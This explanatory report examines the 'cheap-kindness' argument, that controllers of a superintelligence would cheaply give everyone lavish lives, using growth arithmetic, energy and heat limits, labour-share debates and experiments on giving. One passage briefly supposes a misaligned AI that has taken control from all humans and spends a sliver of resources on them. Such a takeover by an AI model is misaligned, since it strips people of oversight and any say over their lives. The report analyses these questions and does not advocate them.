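# The cheap-kindness argument: would a group that controlled superintelligence treat everyone else well because it costs so little?

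## The argument and the terms it needs

The cheap-kindness argument is that if a few people came to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, they would treat everyone else well. The reasoning is that the system would make them immensely rich, and giving everyone else a splendid life would take only a tiny fraction of that wealth, so even a ruling group with a faint concern for others would do it. The writers who make the argument have no common name for it, so this report uses "cheap kindness" for convenience.

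The controllers, or the faction, are the small group whose wishes the superintelligence carries out, which could be a company's leaders, a clique inside a government, or one ruler. The outsiders are everyone else. No such superintelligence exists, and the discussion applies only if somebody builds one that does what its controllers want.

### Why outsiders would have no leverage

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Each of those people can refuse, leave or talk. A group with a large enough AI workforce would need almost none of them. Strikes would not work if nobody needed the labour, and uprisings would fail against machines that did the policing and fighting. Elections might continue,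 but a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care what voters wanted, and events could move too fast for a vote every few years to have much effect.

Scott Alexander's January 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives a historical version of this point. Under capitalism, a country's power came to depend on an educated and fairly independent workforce. These workers used their position to demand democracy, then used democracy to demand a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour ends the dependence that gave them that position. A year later, a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten concluded that if humans still control the AI, politics and law alone would set everyone's income.

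How a small group might get into this position is a separate and speculative question. 80,000 Hours describes officials or executives seizing power through military AI systems loyal to them, a company or country growing until it holds more than 99% of the world's resources, and powerful people using AI to confuse everyone who might organise against them. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider the extreme case in which one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. They think this is more likely with superintelligence than in ordinary times, though they do not call it likely, partly because automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in power without support from the public or even the wider elite.

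The cheap-kindness argument applies after all this has happened. It is a prediction about how the controllers would behave once secure, so it gives no reason to want them in power.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The controllers become vastly rich, because the superintelligence multiplies total output and they command most of it.
2. Lavish lives for all outsiders would cost a tiny fraction of that wealth.
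3. The controllers care at least slightly how outsiders fare.
4. Nothing else the controllers want weighs against the gift.
5. So outsiders live lavishly.

Three quantities connect the controllers' wealth to the cost of the gift. The growth multiple, G, is total output after the AI boom divided by total output today. The living-standard multiple, L, is an outsider's standard of living divided by today's world average. The altruistic share, a, is the fraction of their resources that the controllers spend on outsiders. Suppose that the population stays about the same size, that outsiders make up nearly all of it, and that the controllers hold nearly all output. Raising every outsider to L times today's average then costs about L times today's total output, and the controllers have G times today's total output to pay for it. The gift suffices when

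a ≥ L / G,

which comes to 1% if output grows a thousandfold and outsiders are to live ten times better than today's average person.

The formula shows why the argument assumes so little goodwill. Slight altruism means caring enough about others to help when helping requires almost no sacrifice, but not when it requires a real one. Indifference means giving others' welfare no weight, for or against. In a poor world the two are hard to tell apart, since neither kind of ruler gives anything up. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the difference with a planner who cares a little about animals but mostly about consumers who want cheap meat. The planner permits factory farming while the economy is small, then bans it once the economy has grown enough that the cost to consumers is trivial. A planner with no concern for animals would never ban it, however rich the economy became.

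Premise 4 is needed because controllers may object to the gift even though it takes a tiny share of their resources. They may value rank, which is a positional good, meaning something people value for having more of it than others. To controllers who want to stand far above everyone else, outsiders' comfort is itself a loss. They may also fear that prosperous outsiders would be better able to organise a revolt. The resources can matter too, because the gift takes L times today's output however large G becomes. Growth makes the controllers miss those resources less only if they run out of good uses for more. They never run out if their goal is scope-sensitive, meaning that twice the resources are always about twice as good. The gift is then still a small fraction of everything they have, but the slight altruism of premise 3 has to outweigh a loss that growth does not reduce.

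Each premise needs different evidence. The premises about the controllers' wealth and the price of lavish lives depend on how far and how soon output could grow, and on what people would need. The evidence on the altruism premise is how much the rich give now when giving costs them little, and whether people who win struggles for control are less kind than average. Testing premise 4 means considering status, fear and rival uses of the resources separately. The reasoning as a whole can also be checked by applying it to a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, that has taken control from all humans. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, uses the word pseudokindness for an AI's spending a tiny share of its resources on satisfying the preferences of weaker beings. Anyone who finds the cheap-kindness argument convincing for human rulers has to say whether it is also convincing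 for such an AI.

### From policy aim to reassurance

Bostrom and colleagues supply most of the pieces of this argument, though for a different purpose. They assume superintelligence is coming and ask which policy goals should then get more weight than usual, whatever weight a person gives them now. Two of their allocation goals matter here.

Universal benefit is the goal that everyone who is alive at the transition, or whom it could harm, gets some share of the gains. The share is meant as compensation for risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence would still bear part of the danger of building it, so fairness requires that she share in the benefits if it goes well. On this view, outsiders are owed their share, which is a stronger claim than anything in the cheap-kindness argument.

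The other goal is "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. The goal is to satisfy a wide range of values that need only limited resources, such as a decent income for everyone, once doing so takes a minute fraction of the total. The paper gives two examples: an economy so large that 5% of it would pay every human being $40,000 a year and provide futuristic healthcare, and a state so rich that 0.1% of its output in foreign aid would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether such a state gives 0.1% or 10% might not matter very much, but the difference between 0.1% and nothing matters enormously. The paper concludes that, with such abundance, the priority is to minimise the chance that altruism ends up at zero, rather than to raise its average level.

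This is very close to the cheap-kindness argument, but it is a goal, and the paper never predicts that it will be met. The paper calls for a guaranteed floor, and people do not usually try to guarantee what they expect to happen anyway. It also restricts the goal to values that meet little objection aside from cost, so premise 4 is part of its definition, whereas anyone making a forecast has to establish that premise. The paper describes two ways to reach the goal. Either many actors with different values each keep some influence over the future, or at least one extremely powerful actor happens to be magnanimous in this small way. The cheap-kindness argument relies entirely on the second.

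The forecast came later, in reply to the worry about a "permanent underclass". *Notes on the permanent underclass*, by michael-dean-k, traces the word "underclass" to the economist Gunnar Myrdal in 1963 and to fears that automation would destroy common jobs. In Silicon Valley, people now warn that you have two or three years to escape the permanent underclass. The idea is that once employers can hire AI agents and robots instead of people, anyone without capital will have no way to acquire it, and anyone who is already rich will stay rich permanently.

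The slogan has serious essays behind it. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever human minds can), published in December 2024, Rudolf Laine argued that AI that replaces labour reduces society's incentives to care about humans and makes existing powers more effective and more entrenched. A year later, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell argued that under full automation nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily and worldwide or the rich became unprecedentedly philanthropic. Someone who believes in cheap kindness can accept nearly all of this, including that philanthropy would have to be unprecedented to keep wealth from concentrating,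 because making everyone comfortable might not require philanthropy on an unprecedented scale if G is large enough.

That is roughly the answer Alexander gave in January 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry that only true oligarchs will have a good time, and did not offer it as comfort to the poor. Between human extinction and abundance for all he saw only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture", and he told his readers they would be fine even in those cases. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander thought the worst case for his readers was owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

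After readers reacted strongly to the passage about the moon, Alexander soon restated the case in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* and conceded that he had probably got the tone wrong. If the economy grows a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in shares will have $2.5 million. Someone with no shares will stay as well off as today if charity and government together redistribute 1% of wealth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and many people getting rich from AI have expressed an interest in giving, so he expected redistribution to reach that level. He acknowledged that workers in the first industries AI disrupts might have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

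This reassurance is weaker if a few people control everything. The shares help only if the controllers keep honouring other people's property, and *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong written partly against Alexander, disputes that property rights would survive at all. The 25% comes from governments that answer to voters, so only private charity carries over to a world of controllers and outsiders. Even then, the moon depends on the founder who made the pledge ending up in charge.

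Alexander did not assume that anyone would end up in charge. In the replies to *On Owning Galaxies*, a commenter who is evidently Alexander explains why a chief executive would find it hard to take personal control of a company's AI. He would have to replace the staff who train its behaviour with equally skilled loyalists, have them alter every important model over several months without a whistleblower, and hold a decisive lead over every other company and government. Another commenter objected that Stalin won power largely by appointing loyal people, and a third that a whole company might take control of the world even if its chief executive could not take control of the company. Alexander maintained that a chief executive would find it difficult, but did not call it impossible. In the open thread he listed coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people among the serious concerns,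 as threats to democracy and freedom more than to anybody's income, and urged readers to fight them.

### What "treated well" can mean

People disagree partly because they have different outcomes in mind when they say that outsiders would be fine. The least demanding outcome is survival, which means only that outsiders stay alive. More than 800 million people survive today on less than $3 a day. Comfort means something like the $40,000 a year in Bostrom and colleagues' example, which is two to four times today's world output per person, depending on how one adjusts for prices. Lavish living starts around what counts as rich now and has no obvious upper limit, as the moon example suggests. The conclusion of the cheap-kindness argument is that outsiders would live lavishly, which would also give them survival and comfort for as long as the gift continues.

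The remaining outcome, a secure life with a say in decisions, is not a further point on the same scale. A person of modest means in a working democracy has it, unlike a pampered dependant of an absolute ruler. Security means that nobody can withdraw the outsiders' livelihood at will. A say means that they have some power over the rules they live under, starting with control of their own lives. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that most people want this control badly enough to prefer certain power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives and otherwise none. They therefore want individuals to keep some guaranteed power or a set of inalienable rights, in addition to any income.

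The ratio L / G does not affect this outcome. Letting outsiders vote, or giving them rights that the controllers cannot revoke, takes hardly any resources at any level of wealth. But it requires the controllers to give up control, and economic growth does not leave them with more control to spare. 80,000 Hours similarly separates political power from material welfare, granting that outsiders under concentrated power could be politically disempowered and still materially well off "if the powerful chose to allow it". It considers this possibility worth weighing but not particularly compelling.

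## What a lavish life for everyone would cost, and when it becomes affordable

### The price as a share of output

The rule that the gift suffices when a ≥ L / G assumes a steady population and controllers who hold nearly all output. Both assumptions are easy to relax. If the population grows by a factor n, and the controllers hold only a fraction s of all output, the condition becomes

a ≥ nL / (sG).

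If there were twice as many people and the controllers had only half of everything, the gift would cost four times as large a share of what they have. That matters a lot when G is 100 but hardly at all when G is a million.

If output grew a hundredfold, giving everyone today's average living standard would take 1% of it, and giving everyone ten times that standard would take 10%. After millionfold growth, the shares would be 0.0001% and 0.001%.

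Ten times today's average output per person is a fair marker for where lavish living starts. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that physical output would have to be over ten times what it is now for everyone alive to live as rich Americans do, not counting new luxuries such as made-to-order mansions and round-the-clock personal carers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, envisage enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. A billion-dollar fortune can support spending of perhaps $30 million a year, which is about 2,000 times world output per person. Hundredfold growth could not supply that to everybody, however generous the controllers were, but millionfold growth could do it with 0.2% of output. The actual cost might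 be lower, because some of what a billionaire would envy, such as a much longer healthy life, could be cheap to copy once someone had invented it.

Human company and attention are an exception, because they do not multiply with output. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 interview with Patel, Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argued that goods and services would stay scarce where part of their value comes from a human being's involvement. No amount of economic growth can give everyone ten human servants. Premise 2 is therefore about goods, energy and the services that machines can provide.

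Scott Alexander's figures in the Astral Codex Ten open thread come from the same division with L set to 1. Giving at rate a can support an L as high as a × G. The American charitable rate of 2% would keep everyone at twice today's average after hundredfold growth, and at 20,000 times the average after millionfold growth. Ten times the average after hundredfold growth would take a rate of 10%, five times the American one.

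The 25% of income that Alexander counted as redistributed through government is close to the entire American tax take, part of which pays for things like soldiers and roads and never reaches anyone as income. He also compares a share of wealth with shares of income. If controllers gave away 1% of all wealth once, outsiders would own something that yields an income every year, whereas controllers would have to decide each year whether to give away 1% of income again. Staying "equally well-off" means something different for Americans than for the average person, because American output per person is roughly four to six times the world average, depending on how one adjusts for prices. If both economies grew a hundredfold, 1% of American output would keep Americans where they are, but 1% of world output would keep the world at its present average, which is a much poorer life than Alexander's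 readers lead.

### The price in energy

Energy is a steadier measure than money of what a lavish life requires, because machines that make everything, including more machines, would push the prices of goods towards zero. The average person now uses about 2.3 kilowatts, counting factories, transport and heating, and the average American uses about four times as much.

Suppose each of the world's 8.3 billion people had 100 kilowatts, about forty times the present average. That would total 830 trillion watts, or about two trillionths of the Sun's output of about 383 trillion trillion watts. One trillionth would give each person about 46 kilowatts, still five times what an American uses now. The L / G rule also works with energy in place of money. Here L, the multiple of present average use, is about 43, and G, the Sun's output divided by humanity's present energy use, is about 20 trillion.

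One hundred kilowatts per person is lavish by present standards, but it would be enough for only about ten minutes a day in a large business jet, which burns fuel at about 15 megawatts in cruise. A megawatt each would allow about an hour and a half of flying a day and would use only about twenty trillionths of the Sun's output.

If outsiders were to go on living on Earth under natural daylight, controllers who surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a gap for the light that reaches the planet. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. This is the area of the planet's disc, which has a radius of 6,371 kilometres, divided by the surface area of a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres, the distance between Earth and the Sun. The light let through would carry about 200 times as much power as giving everyone 100 kilowatts would take, but still less than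 a billionth of the Sun's output. How much the controllers would mind losing that energy depends on what else they want it for.

These estimates assume that a very long expansion into space has already happened. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the Sun's output at about a billion times the sunlight reaching Earth (2.2 billion is closer). It notes that an agreement not to seize unclaimed resources in space would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by roughly that factor. Such an agreement might be wise for other reasons, but the estimates in trillionths would not apply under it.

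### The limit on Earth

On Earth the constraint is heat, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as warmth. If each of 8.3 billion people used 100 kilowatts, the heat spread over the planet's 510 trillion square metres of surface would come to about 1.6 watts per square metre. A megawatt each would come to about 16. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by roughly 3°C. By the same proportion, 100 kilowatts each would add a little over 1°C and a megawatt each about 12°C, though the second estimate is unreliable because the proportion may not hold that far.

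Today's human energy use releases less than 0.04 watts per square metre, so waste heat is hardly a problem yet, but rapid growth would quickly make it one. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used simple theoretical models to estimate that a planet like Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its inhabitants' energy use grew by about 1% a year, whether the energy came from its star or from sources on the planet such as nuclear or fossil fuels. A thousand years of 1% growth is about fourteen doublings, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the same level in about fourteen years.

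Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. But supplying 100 kilowatts per person this way would mean covering roughly a seventh of the world's land with panels, assuming they turn a fifth of the light into electricity. Energy beamed down from orbit or released by reactors would all be added heat.

A lavish life for everyone would take a much larger share of the energy available on Earth than of the energy available across the solar system. If the controllers wanted to keep added heat below 1.6 watts per square metre, the energy they could release on Earth, beyond the sunlight already falling there, would be about forty times humanity's present use. Giving everyone 100 kilowatts from such sources would use up the whole allowance, so any factories or data centres the controllers ran on the planet would have to compete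 with outsiders for it. Slight altruism would then have to be enough to make them give up close to 100% of that energy. They could avoid this by moving industry or people into space, shading the planet slightly, or finding ways for people to live well on less energy, which better technology would surely help with. The limit hardly matters at $40,000 a year, since many countries reach that income on a few kilowatts per person, but it begins to matter for more extravagant versions of the promise.

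### How fast the price could fall

Premise 1 needs output to grow enormously, and how much it reassures outsiders depends on how soon that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. A century of growth at 3% a year, close to the world's recent pace, multiplies output by about 19. Giving everyone today's average income would then take about 5% of output, and giving everyone ten times that would take more than half, so this progress alone would not make a lavish life for everyone cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an explosion in industrial production to follow the one in research, and the cheap-kindness argument relies mostly on that later stage.

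Binder's estimate is the most concrete available because it uses records of what industries buy from one another. The American government publishes tables covering 402 industries, which show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a tonne of aluminium and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Binder supposed that robots and computer chips could replace every worker, counted them as ordinary manufactured goods, and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

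If the controllers held all output and it doubled every year from the start, the share needed for each level of gift would fall as shown below. Bare survival here means about $3 a day, roughly a twentieth of world output per person.

| Years of growth | Output, as a multiple of today's | Bare survival | Today's average | Ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 100% | impossible |
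| 1 | 2 | 2.5% | 50% | impossible |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6% | 12.5% | impossible |
| 6 | 64 | 0.08% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.000005% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

If output doubles every D years, controllers with altruistic share a can afford a gift of level L after D × log₂(L / a) years. Controllers who are ten times stingier delay the gift by only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years if output doubles yearly. This is why people who accept the argument care little whether the controllers are slightly or very slightly generous. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the same tenfold difference would delay the gift by almost eighty years.

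Yearly doubling from the start is too fast, though, and Binder does not claim it. The machine economy begins from almost nothing, and investors would outbid everybody else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. In his simulations, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. If the whole economy grew as fast as electricity generation for those six years, output would be four times today's level, and giving everyone today's average living standard would take 25% of it, compared with 1.6% in the table. If output then doubled every year, giving everyone ten times today's average would take 1% of output in about year fourteen.

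The growth multiple also doesn't show what the economy produces. Binder's yearly doubling is the maximum rate, at which nearly all output goes back into machines, materials, energy and factories. If only half the output were reinvested, the economy would double about every twenty months, and so would the flow of goods to people. He thinks half is a conservative assumption, because competing countries and companies would reinvest most of what they made. He still concludes that within a decade or so of full automation everyone could have a wealthy American's living standards, and that the main constraints would be political. His calculation supports premises 1 and 2 over ten or fifteen years if AI can do all human work, which Binder says current systems are not close to doing.

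### Who would receive the income

If wages kept pace with output, outsiders would not need anyone's kindness. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why wages might not. Historically, machines and workers have made each other more productive. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and the value of labour rose. This kept the share of income going to owners of capital between about 20% and 40% in rich countries, however much capital they accumulated. Robots that can do any job would remove this limit, because new machines would be useful without new workers. Owners could then keep accumulating capital without it becoming less useful, and their share of income would rise towards 100%.

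Few people own much capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own, and the bottom half own about 1% of publicly traded shares while the richest 1% own 54%. A typical family's wealth is its house, which isn't used to build robots. The fastest-growing companies tend to be private, so ordinary savers cannot buy into them, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to bring foreign machines to underused workers. Alexander's advice to hold some shares through the transition is good for someone who has $25,000, but most outsiders have less than that.

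Sources disagree about whether labour's share of income is already falling. *Why Is Concentrated Wealth a Problem?* (Wolfers and Vanek Smith, 2026) reports that workers' share of American national income has just reached a record low. Imas told Patel that some of the apparent decline comes from changes in accounting, and cited work that finds no fall when the accounting stays the same. Resolving this dispute would tell us little about the future, since, as Trammell pointed out in the same interview, no product has yet been completely automated if one counts the labour that went into making the machines that make it.

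The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income reaches zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task, which leaves labour worthless, or capital grows without end. Endless growth requires the return on the next machine to always exceed the return savers demand plus the machine's loss of value. Rapid progress makes that harder, because it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, new machines have to earn more than 33% a year indefinitely. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with owners taking 70% or 80% of income and workers keeping the rest.

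Binder's growth rate would easily clear a 33% hurdle while it lasted, but he does not claim that it would last for ever. The cheap-kindness argument requires a large G, not permanent growth at that rate. A worker's living standard depends on total output as well as labour's share. If the share fell from 60% to 1% while output grew a hundredfold, total wages would still be two-thirds higher than today. Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay in January 2026 explaining that by full automation they mean that production no longer requires labour, and that wages could still be very high.

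This gives outsiders a partial hedge. If Albrecht is right that accumulation runs into limits, G is smaller and the gift costs more, but people still earn something and so need a smaller one. If he is wrong, wages may vanish as a share of income, but the gift becomes extremely cheap. The hedge fails in one case, which Albrecht mentions in passing. If machines can replace people in every task but are only slightly cheaper, firms switch to machines, labour's share goes to zero, and output hardly grows. Outsiders then need the whole gift, which costs close to 100% of output.

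The scenario in Trammell and Patel's essay also does not, by itself, put a group in control. The owners in it are a whole class of rich people and their heirs, and wealth takes time to concentrate through saving and investment returns. Control by a small faction would satisfy premise 1 more directly. Forethought's essay suggests that whoever controls superintelligence might control the world, partly because the AI's labour would quickly make up more than 99% of the economy. In both cases outsiders have no income of their own, but under a faction there may be no independent government left to tax the owners.

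### The years when the gift is still expensive

The dangerous period comes after people lose their wages and before the economy has grown enough to make up for the loss. Machines can undercut human workers before they produce abundance. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks. If it ran day and night for three years, it would cost a little over a dollar an hour before power, repairs and computing. Nobody could earn much more than that for work the robot did equally well, and food and rent would be no cheaper, at least at first.

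Wages might hold up for some people in the meantime. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *the industrial explosion* describes a first stage where AI directs human manual workers. It guesses that workers would become twice as productive, firms would run three times better and twice as many people would do manual work, raising physical output about tenfold. Binder likewise thinks factories might hire more people during the building boom. These jobs would help an electrician more than a bookkeeper in their fifties whose office had just closed, and they would end when there were enough robots.

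Slight altruism is not enough in these years, because help is still expensive. If output doubled every year, controllers who spent 1% of their resources on others could give everyone today's average income after six or seven years, and ten times that after ten. The slower start that Binder describes would add about four years to each figure. Until then, under this rule, controllers exactly as kind as the argument assumes would still give people less than they need.

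Giving early also costs more than the table suggests, because rapid growth depends on reinvestment. Suppose output doubles each year if the controllers reinvest all of it, and grows proportionately less if they reinvest less. If they begin paying for today's average living standard after one year, when output is twice today's level, output in the following years is 3, 5 and 9 times today's instead of 4, 8 and 16. For as long as the growth continues, they have about half of what they would have had, even though by year twenty the yearly payment is a tiny fraction of their income. If they start in year three, they lose an eighth of everything that comes later, and if they start in year six, they lose a sixty-fourth. Each year they wait halves the loss, so controllers who care only slightly always have a reason to start next year instead. Well-meaning philanthropists would have the same reason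 to wait. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit themselves to spending slowly.

The same model also allows a more hopeful reading. Growth has to stop somewhere, and if the controllers' wealth eventually levels off at the same ceiling with or without the early gift, the gift only delays when they reach it. Starting the payments after one year delays the controllers by a year, and starting after three years delays them by about ten weeks. Keeping everybody alive on $3 a day from the first day would delay them by about four weeks. Controllers with nothing to fear might well accept such a delay, but those in a race might not, since in an economy that doubles every year a rival with a two-year lead has four times the production. The delay matters most while the controllers are still insecure, which may also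 be when outsiders most need help.

Alexander's concession about the first workers to be displaced went some way towards this. He allowed that they could be a very large group and that their trouble could outlast their savings. He objected only to calling them a permanent underclass, since their suffering would be temporary. In the same thread he printed a reader's account of China that he had not confirmed. China's economy has grown tenfold in 25 years, yet the reader described widespread youth unemployment and government workers who had gone more than a year without pay. Alexander took this as a sign that people's lives can get worse even as wealth increases greatly.

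For people with savings or a working welfare state, "temporary" may be accurate. Governments already redistribute far more than the 5% of output needed for the whole world's bare survival, and a country that kept its institutions could support its own people for several years. People with neither could die during six years without an income, and a struggle for power would cause further deaths. The cheap-kindness argument doesn't cover anyone who dies before the price has fallen.

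Governments could also change the timing. According to Forethought's essay, most political leaders will probably dislike very rapid growth, because an economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilising for them too. The essay suggests ways to slow growth, such as international rules that require human supervision of robots. Such rules would keep people in paid work for longer, but they would also delay the year in which a lavish life for everyone becomes cheap. That is a reasonable trade for outsiders as long as their wages last until then.

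## How much people give when giving costs them little

Even as helping outsiders takes fewer resources, the controllers will help only if they care enough to give them up, which is premise 3. Nobody has controlled a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from people and institutions with less power: students in laboratory games, households that received someone else's post, billionaires, and the governments of rich countries.

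### The giver who spends a fixed share

The sums so far have kept the altruistic share, a, the same however rich the controllers become. A simple economic model explains when that would happen. A controller has resources W, spends c on themselves and gives g to outsiders, so that c + g = W. Their satisfaction is

(1 − a) log c + a log g.

The logarithms mean that doubling either kind of spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction, whatever the starting level. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much outsiders matter to the controller. One more dollar for the controller adds (1 − a)/c, and one more dollar for outsiders adds a/g. The best split makes the two equal, which gives

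g = aW.

A controller who puts 1% of the weight on outsiders' welfare therefore gives away 1% of their resources at every level of wealth, and outsiders' living standards rise as fast as the economy grows. Scott Alexander's calculation relies on a giver like this.

If outsiders already have a total income of y, the best gift becomes aW − (1 − a)y, or nothing when that is negative. With a at 1%, the controller gives nothing until it has 99 times as much as all the outsiders together. Nobody is close to that today, since even a fortune of $1 trillion is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. So somebody who gives nothing to the world at large now might still support everyone once wages had vanished and the faction held nearly all output. But a person with no concern for outsiders also gives nothing now, so we can't tell the two apart by their donations.

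The fixed share also depends on the model's use of logarithms. If the controller's satisfaction rose in proportion to their own spending, as it would with a scope-sensitive goal, they would give a fixed amount, and its share of their resources would shrink towards zero as they got richer. If their own wants eventually ran out, the share would rise. So it matters how people's giving changes when they get richer or when help gets cheaper, as well as how much they give now.

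### Dictator games

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets them decide how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say. The stranger resembles someone outside the group that controls superintelligence, since neither has anything to bargain with. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. According to the summary in *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, dictators gave away 28% of the money on average, and about 64% gave something.

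One of Engel's statistical models treats whether people give as a separate decision from how much they give. Bostrom and colleagues argued that whether outsiders get anything matters far more to them than how much they get, so the worrying figure is the 36% who gave nothing. Some of them may have thought that the stranger, often a fellow student, didn't need the money.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people give more when giving is cheaper. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger, varying what a token was worth to each. If a token was worth four points to the student and one to the stranger, every point the stranger received cost the student four. With the values reversed, every point the stranger received cost the student a quarter of a point. The experimenters carried out one of each student's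 decisions, chosen at random, and paid ten cents a point.

| Cost to the student of each $1 the stranger received | Share of tokens passed |
|---|---|
| $4.00 | 8.5% |
| $3.00 | 20% |
| $2.00 | 21% |
| $1.00 | 23% |
| $0.50 | 31% |
| $0.33 | 32% |
| $0.25 | 37% |

Only 34 students faced the lowest and highest prices, so those rows are less reliable than the others. Still, these students passed a larger share of their tokens when the stranger gained more from it, instead of a fixed share at every price, which gives the cheap-kindness argument some support.

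The average hides large differences between people. Forty students, or 23%, kept everything at every price. Another 43 were close to perfectly selfish. Andreoni and Miller fitted a curve to their choices, which predicts that they would give about 5% when a dollar for the stranger costs a dollar, 32% when it costs 25 cents, and 99% when it costs one cent. The last figure is unreliable because one cent is far outside the range of prices the students faced, and Andreoni and Miller warn that their predictions may be weak outside that range. They also point out that someone who looked perfectly selfish might have responded to a wider range of prices, so the 23% may include some slight altruists.

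Getting richer doesn't obviously make giving cheaper in this experiment's sense, since a controller who gives away a tonne of steel has a tonne less of it, however much steel there is. Giving does become cheaper if the controllers mostly want things that machines can't multiply, such as human company, because they then give up little of what they want when they supply outsiders with machine-made goods. Otherwise the relevant comparison is between people with different amounts to divide. Students in the experiment gave away 24.5% of $6 and 23% of $10, which is roughly a fixed share, but the step from $6 to $10 is a poor guide to growth of a thousandfold or more.

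Two other findings are less comforting. Controllers could take from outsiders as well as give to them. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the data behind Engel's study and found his results robust, except that dictators give significantly less when they can also take the stranger's money. Controllers might also have nobody watching them. Andreoni and Miller mention two studies in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and the average gifts in those studies were 9% and 15%.

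### Whether rich people are less generous

Students dividing $10 may behave differently from people with fortunes. Maastricht University's *Millionaires are happy to give* describes an experiment in which more than 600 Dutch millionaires each received €100 to divide with a partner. Those with a low-income partner gave away €71.40 on average, and 45.6% gave the whole €100. The millionaires were bank customers with more than €1 million in liquid wealth, as *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* explains, and the low-income partners earned less than €12,500 a year.

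For these people €100 was less than 0.01% of their wealth, so this is about as close as an experiment has come to giving that is almost free. They gave far more than people usually do in dictator games. But the researchers provided the money, found the recipient and asked the millionaires how much to give. A millionaire could send €100 of their own money to a poor person every week for about half a percent of €1 million a year, and the experiment doesn't measure how many do.

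Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided that problem by studying people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They put letters addressed to somebody else through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. People could see that each envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash or a card that only the grandson could turn into money. The rich households, whose average wealth was about €2.5 million, sent on 81% of the letters, while the poor households sent on 38%.

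Poverty probably explains more of the gap than character does. Poor households were less likely to return cash than the card, and they returned fewer letters as more time passed since payday. An earlier version, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, concluded that the two groups' concern for others did not differ after adjusting for the pressures of poverty and the value of money to each group. The published version still finds a sizeable difference after similar adjustments and does not claim to explain it. Neither version finds the rich more selfish than the poor.

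The letters also test kindness that takes very little effort. People surveyed by the researchers thought that reposting one would take about three minutes, yet the rich failed to return about a fifth of them, so even a small effort may put people off. In *Human altruistic tendencies vary with both the costliness of selfless acts*, Grueter, Ingram and colleagues (2016) dropped 300 letters around Perth, Australia, half of them without a stamp, and found that people's willingness to help varied with the cost and the status of the suburb.

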